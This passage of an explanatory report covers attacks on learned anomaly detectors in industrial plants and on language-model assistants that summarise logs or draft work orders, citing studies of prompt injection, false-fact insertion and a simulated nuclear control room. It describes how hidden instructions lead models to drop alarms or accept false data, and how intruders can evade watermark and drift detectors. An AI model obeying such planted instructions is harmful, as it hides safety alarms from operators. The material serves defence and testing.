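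On data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels, one detector flagged 82.8% of random errors in a single channel. The researchers then paired sets of one to four channels with four tasks, such as judging the condition of a pump, and found blind spots in 64.7% of the pairs. When they used Γ to decide which cases to test first, a median of four out of ten tests revealed an attack that succeeded without an alarm, compared with none when they tested in random order.

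A simpler ranking based only on possible harm did equally well, so Γ is more useful for explaining a weakness than for finding it. Neither ranking provides a guarantee. Γ describes only very small changes, and a large change may reach a blind spot that the calculation missed.

### Authenticated sensors

All these guarantees become stronger if an attacker cannot falsify the readings of certain sensors. An authenticated sensor sends each reading with a code that nobody can compute without the sensor's secret key, and a counter that shows when an old reading has been sent again. Urbina and colleagues could alter readings on their way to the PLC because the testbed's network protocol had no authentication.

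An authenticated level sensor determines the toy tank's state by itself, like the protected meter in the toy grid. An authenticated pressure sensor that measures depth to within 5 centimetres also stops the hidden drift from growing, because any larger gap between the two readings reveals the intruder. Chebolu and colleagues found a similar effect in a model that predicts crop yields from five data sources. Six of the 31 possible sets of sources that an attacker might control had harmful blind spots, and adding direct checks on two sources removed them all.

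The utility has to distribute and renew the keys, replace sensors that cannot compute the codes, and decide what the PLC should do when a code is wrong. If the PLC rejects the reading, an expired key can disable a healthy sensor. Like a PLC's signature, a correct code does not show that a reading is true. For example, if somebody has blocked the pipe to a pressure sensor, the sensor can send a false reading with a correct code.

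### Physical watermarking

A physical watermark helps to show whether readings reflect the plant's current state. The controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands, and the detector checks that the readings respond to it. This exposes replayed readings, which the drift bound can miss. For example, an intruder might drain the toy tank through a pipe that the equation leaves out while replaying old readings that match the pump's current commands.

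*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) gives the residual for a linear plant as

$$r_{t+1} = z_{t+1} - A z_t - B(\bar{u}_t + e_t)$$

where *z* is the reported state, *ū* the ordinary command and *e* the secret signal. The matrices *A* and *B* describe how the plant evolves and how it responds to commands. In normal operation, the genuine readings contain the effect of *e*, so subtracting it leaves only noise. Replayed readings do not contain it, so the subtraction leaves a trace of *e* in the residual.

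Suppose the toy tank has a variable-speed pump, and the controller randomly raises or lowers its speed by 5% every minute, which moves the level up or down by 0.1 centimetres. The detector multiplies each residual by 1 or −1, depending on the direction of the secret change, and averages the results. The average is close to zero with genuine readings and close to −0.1 with replayed ones. If the residuals have ordinary noise of 0.3 centimetres, the average over 100 minutes is uncertain by about 0.03, so the replay is easy to detect. With a 10% change in speed, 25 minutes would be enough.

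A stronger signal therefore detects replay sooner, but it also makes the plant harder to control. In the tank, random changes of 0.1 centimetres would typically add up to less than 3 centimetres over ten hours, which hardly matters. The larger drawback would be the need for a variable-speed pump and the wear from changing its speed every minute. For a drone that has to hold its position precisely, the disturbance itself could be a problem.

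Designers usually look for the watermark signal that makes detection most likely while keeping the loss of control performance within a limit. They can reduce this loss by applying the watermark only periodically, a method cited in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026). *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) describes another method, DynaMark, which learns to adjust the signal to the operating conditions and to the detector's confidence that an attack is under way.

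The watermark signal has to stay secret, because an intruder who can read the PLC's commands could calculate its effect and add that to the old readings. He can also avoid replay altogether. If he drains 1 centimetre a minute through the hidden pipe and adds the lost height back to the live readings, the altered readings still respond to the watermark and agree with the equation. Revealing the falling level would require an authenticated sensor or a manual measurement.

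## Running learned monitors in real plants

Mathematical guarantees require accurate equations, trustworthy sensors or both, and many plants have neither. The harm a deceived detector can do then depends on how engineers connect it to the plant and on what operators do when it raises an alarm or fails to raise one.

### What plants use

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists the places in a plant where operators use or might use machine learning. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology means industrial control systems and similar equipment.

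| Part of the plant | Examples of use |
|---|---|
| PLCs | Small trained models that look for local anomalies, balance loads or keep the process in a safe state |
| SCADA system | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| Historian and other site-wide systems | Predicting when machines need maintenance, recommending actions to operators |
| Business networks | Detecting threats in plant and office data, language models that help with paperwork |

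The list does not distinguish established uses from potential ones. Elsewhere, the guidance states outright that some modern PLCs already run small trained models and that suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices, for example to predict how a power grid's frequency will change. The oil company BP and security suppliers such as Darktrace and Nozomi Networks contributed to the document, but it does not report what they run or sell. Learned monitoring is clearly in use outside the laboratory, but the guidance gives no figures on how many plants rely on it or how well it works there.

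### Why a deceived detector would be hard to recognise

Attackers do falsify what operators see. In April 2026, CISA warned that a group affiliated with Iran was exploiting PLCs exposed to the internet. According to Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems*, the attackers tampered with the PLCs' project files and the data on operators' screens, which disrupted operations and caused financial losses. The April warning covered Rockwell Automation PLCs. A July update added Siemens, Schneider Electric and other manufacturers, according to Edwards (2026) in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*.

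Neither account mentions a learned detector, and Stuxnet did not involve one, so none of these is a confirmed case of someone deliberately deceiving one. The lack of confirmed cases here is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful deception raises no alarm and leaves nothing to investigate.

Intrusions can be hard for human defenders to detect. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes how CISA staff posed as intruders at two critical infrastructure organisations that had asked for the test. At one of them, the team took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff ever flagging it.

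Even when a utility discovers an attack that its detector missed, it may not be able to tell whether the attacker fooled the detector or the detector missed the attack on its own. The autoencoder that Erba and colleagues tested on WADI missed about a third of the attack readings when nobody was trying to fool it. The damage may also look like ordinary wear. To prove deception, investigators would have to compare the data the detector received with an independent record of what the plant was doing. A utility that keeps only the historian's records can't do this, because the historian would contain the false values too.

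### Limiting what a deceived detector can do

Suppose the utility that owns the toy tank buys a learned detector. The utility's engineers assume that someone will eventually fool the detector, and they set up the plant accordingly.

Operators first send a copy of every reading from the plant's network to the detector's computer through a device that cannot pass anything back. An intruder who takes over that computer then cannot use it to reach the PLC. CISA and its partners recommend this kind of arrangement, but it only blocks traffic into the plant, so false readings can still reach the detector. It also rules out some devices with built-in AI that need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without one.

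The detector can send an alarm to the operator's screen but cannot control the pump. The float switch stays in place as the kind of simple backup that Simplex relies on. There is also a gauge on the side of the tank and a hand switch at the pump. The staff practise using both, since people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails.

The utility logs every reading the detector receives, every score it computes and the version of the model that computed it. It sends the logs to a separate computer that nobody can alter from the plant's network. CISA recommended a separate, tamper-protected platform for security and operational logs in an alert of 30 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The alert concerned intruders who use AI to attack faster, but the same logs would help the utility discover that its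 detector had been deceived.

Retraining needs the most care. The guidance encourages operators to keep refining their models with new plant data and to test them in simulation first, but it gives no rule for how long to hold back new data or when to reject it. The toy utility therefore adopts the delay and the reference tests that protect against poisoning, and keeps its older models so that it can restore one. If it does, the engineers also have to delete the suspect records from the training set, or the next retraining would teach the restored model the same false data.

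### One false alarm and one missed attack

The tank is filling and has reached 3 metres when firefighters open a hydrant, doubling the town's water use to 2 centimetres a minute. The pump adds water at the same rate, so the level stops rising. A detector based on the cumulative-sum test cannot distinguish this from a frozen sensor, so it raises a false alarm in the seventh minute.

The operator reads the gauge on the tank, which also shows 3 metres, and learns the rest from a phone call. The false alarm has taken a few minutes of her time. If the detector had been able to stop the pump, the level would have fallen by 2 centimetres a minute during the fire, leaving only 1 metre of water after 100 minutes.

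She records the cause, and the engineers keep that hour's data out of the training set until they can add a signal for hydrant use. Without that signal, the retrained detector might learn that a steady level is normal while the pump runs, and would then miss a frozen sensor.

Suppose an intruder controls the level reading and wants the tank to overflow. The tank starts filling from 2 metres, and each minute he reports only half of the true rise. Every residual is 0.5 centimetres, the same as the detector's allowance, so if we ignore noise the cumulative sum stays at zero. After 280 minutes the screen shows 3.4 metres, but the true level is 4.8. The float switch then cuts the pump's power and lights a warning lamp through its own wire, 20 minutes before the tank would have overflowed.

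The operator compares the gauge with the screen and finds the reading is wrong by 1.4 metres. She can't yet tell whether a faulty sensor or an intruder caused the error, so she switches the pump to manual. The town can draw on the tank for more than four and a half hours before the level falls to 2 metres and somebody has to run the pump by hand. The logs show when the reported level began to rise too slowly. The engineers delete the data recorded since the gauge and the screen last agreed. If they have retrained the detector since then, they also restore an older model.

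Although the detector failed completely in this case, the harm was small. But the float switch protects only against overflow. If the intruder emptied the tank instead, the utility would need a second switch near the bottom to protect the pumps that draw from it.

### How text can steer a language model

Large language models, the models behind chatbots, can summarise a plant's logs, explain an alarm or draft a work order. Some act as agents, meaning they can also use software tools, for example to send the work order. According to CISA and its partners, plants typically use language models in their business networks, sometimes with data exported from the control system. The agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

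A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in the material, an attack called prompt injection. In a plant, the instruction might be in a supplier's manual, a technician's note or a device name in a log.

Suppose an assistant summarises the toy tank's log for the morning shift, and an attacker adds a maintenance note telling it to leave out level alarms. The detector may correctly raise an alarm at 3 a.m., but the morning shift never reads about it. The attacker does not have to tamper with a sensor or know anything about the detector. The utility can avoid this by showing alarms directly on the operator's screen and using the assistant only to explain them.

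*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested hidden instructions in ordinary security logs rather than in an industrial plant. Each test used 200 logs and gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model. Direct commands to override the original instructions did not work. When the model had to classify logs, the most effective attacks were instructions to take on a different role. Summaries were substantially more vulnerable than classifications or proposed remedies. This is a problem for utilities because summarising is one of the most obvious uses of an assistant. One of the study's three defences, restricting the format of the answer, is also harder to apply to summaries because they are free text.

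### Tests in industrial settings

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested targeted injection attacks on industrial documents and knew of no earlier study of such attacks. Five models carried out six tasks, such as writing inspection reports and drafting work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. The researchers either hid an instruction in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. They report 3,000 trials with an injection, although the design they describe would give 4,500.

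The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of trials, but that average depends mainly on the choice of models. Three of the five were small open models, with success rates between 84% and 90%. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which the paper identifies inconsistently. Attacks succeeded in 57.0% of trials when the instruction was hidden in the document and 73.2% when it was in the prompt.

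In the work-order task, attacks that told the model to leave something out succeeded 27% of the time, while those that replaced a true fact with a false one succeeded 97% of the time. Even Claude accepted false facts in 45% of trials across all tasks. Watson and colleagues suggest that a replaced fact looks like an ordinary correction. A better model might not solve this, because nothing in the text shows whether the correction is genuine. They recommend checking documents against several sources, which is also how a plant can catch a false sensor reading.

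In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave language models much more responsibility by having five copies of a model run the control room of a simulated nuclear power plant, each in a different role, such as reactor operator or safety adviser. An attacker program, posing for example as a manager or a supplier, sent them up to ten messages per session. After each message, it learned roughly what had happened and could adapt. An attack succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions, as determined by the simulator rather than by another language model.

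When attacks were generated separately for each model, 23.7% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also tested ten added safeguards, such as requiring two operators to agree on important actions. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded without and with them.

| Start of the session | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
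| Normal operation | Yes | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal operation | No | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Accident | Yes | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Accident | No | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the same safeguards can help one model and harm another, but the evidence for harm is weak. Each percentage comes from about 72 sessions, so a rise from 33.3% to 43.1% could easily be chance. The fall from 18.1% to 1.4% is unlikely to be chance, and so is the difference between 1.4% and 43.1% for two models with identical safeguards. A supplier therefore can't test safeguards with one model and assume they will protect another.

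When the researchers replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models, the attacks succeeded only 8.7% to 12.1% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from worst to best. The replayed messages could not adapt to the model they faced, so these lower rates probably understate the risk. The sessions were also a selected subset, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly. Fifty sessions succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four. Requiring all four models to approve an action would therefore have stopped all these attacks, but it might also delay an urgent action in a real emergency.

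### Checking an assistant against physics

An engineer can also leave the language model as it is and check its decisions with a separate program. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tried this in *ConfGuard* with an agent that plans maintenance for simulated aircraft engines. A learned model first estimates how many more cycles an engine can run. The language model then reads this estimate and the relevant manual and sends a work order.

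The program adds an error margin of about 28 cycles to each side of the estimate, which gives a lower end *ℓ* and an upper end *u*. A fixed rule turns this range into a decision:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{maintain now} & \text{if } u < 25 \\ \text{no action} & \text{if } \ell > 60 \\ \text{inspect} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An estimate of 70 cycles has a range of 42 to 98, and the decision is to inspect. If a false bulletin in the manual causes the language model to order immediate maintenance, the program rejects the order.

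A second check guards against false sensor data. An engine's remaining life, measured in cycles, cannot go up, and it falls by at most one for each cycle the engine runs. If the estimate was 70 a moment ago and is now 5, the program ignores the new estimate and calls a human planner. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against a language model given a defensive prompt, with and without the two checks.

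| Attack | Prompt alone | Rule only | Rule and engine-life check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that changes the urgency | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Text that changes other details, such as part numbers | 18% | 18% | 16% |
| False sensor data | 54% | 88% | 12% |

The 0% is guaranteed, as Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge, because the program rejects any urgency that differs from the rule's. In effect, the rule sets the urgency and the language model only fills in the rest of the form. The 88% shows the danger of applying such a rule to false data. The language model had cautiously ordered an inspection in 102 of 300 such cases, but the rule overrode it and required the immediate maintenance indicated by the false data.

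The engine-life check is also vulnerable to slow attacks because it compares each estimate with earlier ones that it accepted. An attacker who shifts the estimates gradually can shift the comparison too. An idealised attacker doing this could trigger needless maintenance in 64% of the readings from healthy engines. The two checks together sent 8% of normal decisions to a human planner. The team tested all this on simulated engines.

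### What the official texts demand

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. It recommends regular attacks by friendly testers and advises operators to learn how often a model misses problems or raises false alarms, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate for either. Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that in April 2026, agencies from five countries also advised organisations to introduce AI agents in small steps and keep humans in charge of them. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, about an October 2026 publication, refers to the December 2025 guidance without mentioning any revision.

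Vassilev and colleagues' vocabulary for describing attacks is also voluntary. It is meant to give other standards and guides a common language, so a supplier can use it to describe a test, but it doesn't provide a test to pass. NIST corrected the file in April 2025 and noted another error that June. An OECD database entry updated in May 2026 still lists the March 2025 edition.

As adopted in 2024, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts to manipulate them, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Suppliers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Article sets no minimum for accuracy or robustness.

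These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

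Many learned detectors may not fall under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. In critical infrastructure, Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component, and the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Article 15 therefore probably applies to a model that warns of dangerous water pressure but not to a detector that only looks for intruders. A product that does both would be harder to classify.

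| Text | Legally binding | Minimum robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance by CISA and partners | No | None |
| NIST vocabulary | No | None |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |

If no test is prescribed, a supplier can choose the one that makes its monitor look best. For example, a supplier of the autoencoder that Erba and colleagues tested on WADI could truthfully report a recall of 0.68 and omit that it fell to 0.12 against a white-box attacker with one PLC.

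Technical standards may eventually specify which test to use. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, says the EU postponed the deadlines partly so the standards would be ready first. CISA and its partners observed in 2025 that existing international AI standards mostly suit ordinary computer systems. Until standards for plants exist, a utility can write the test into its purchase contract. The contract would have to specify which sensors the attacker controls, what the attacker knows about the detector, and the highest false-alarm rate the operators will accept. It should also require the supplier to repeat the test after every retraining, because the old result doesn't apply to the new model.
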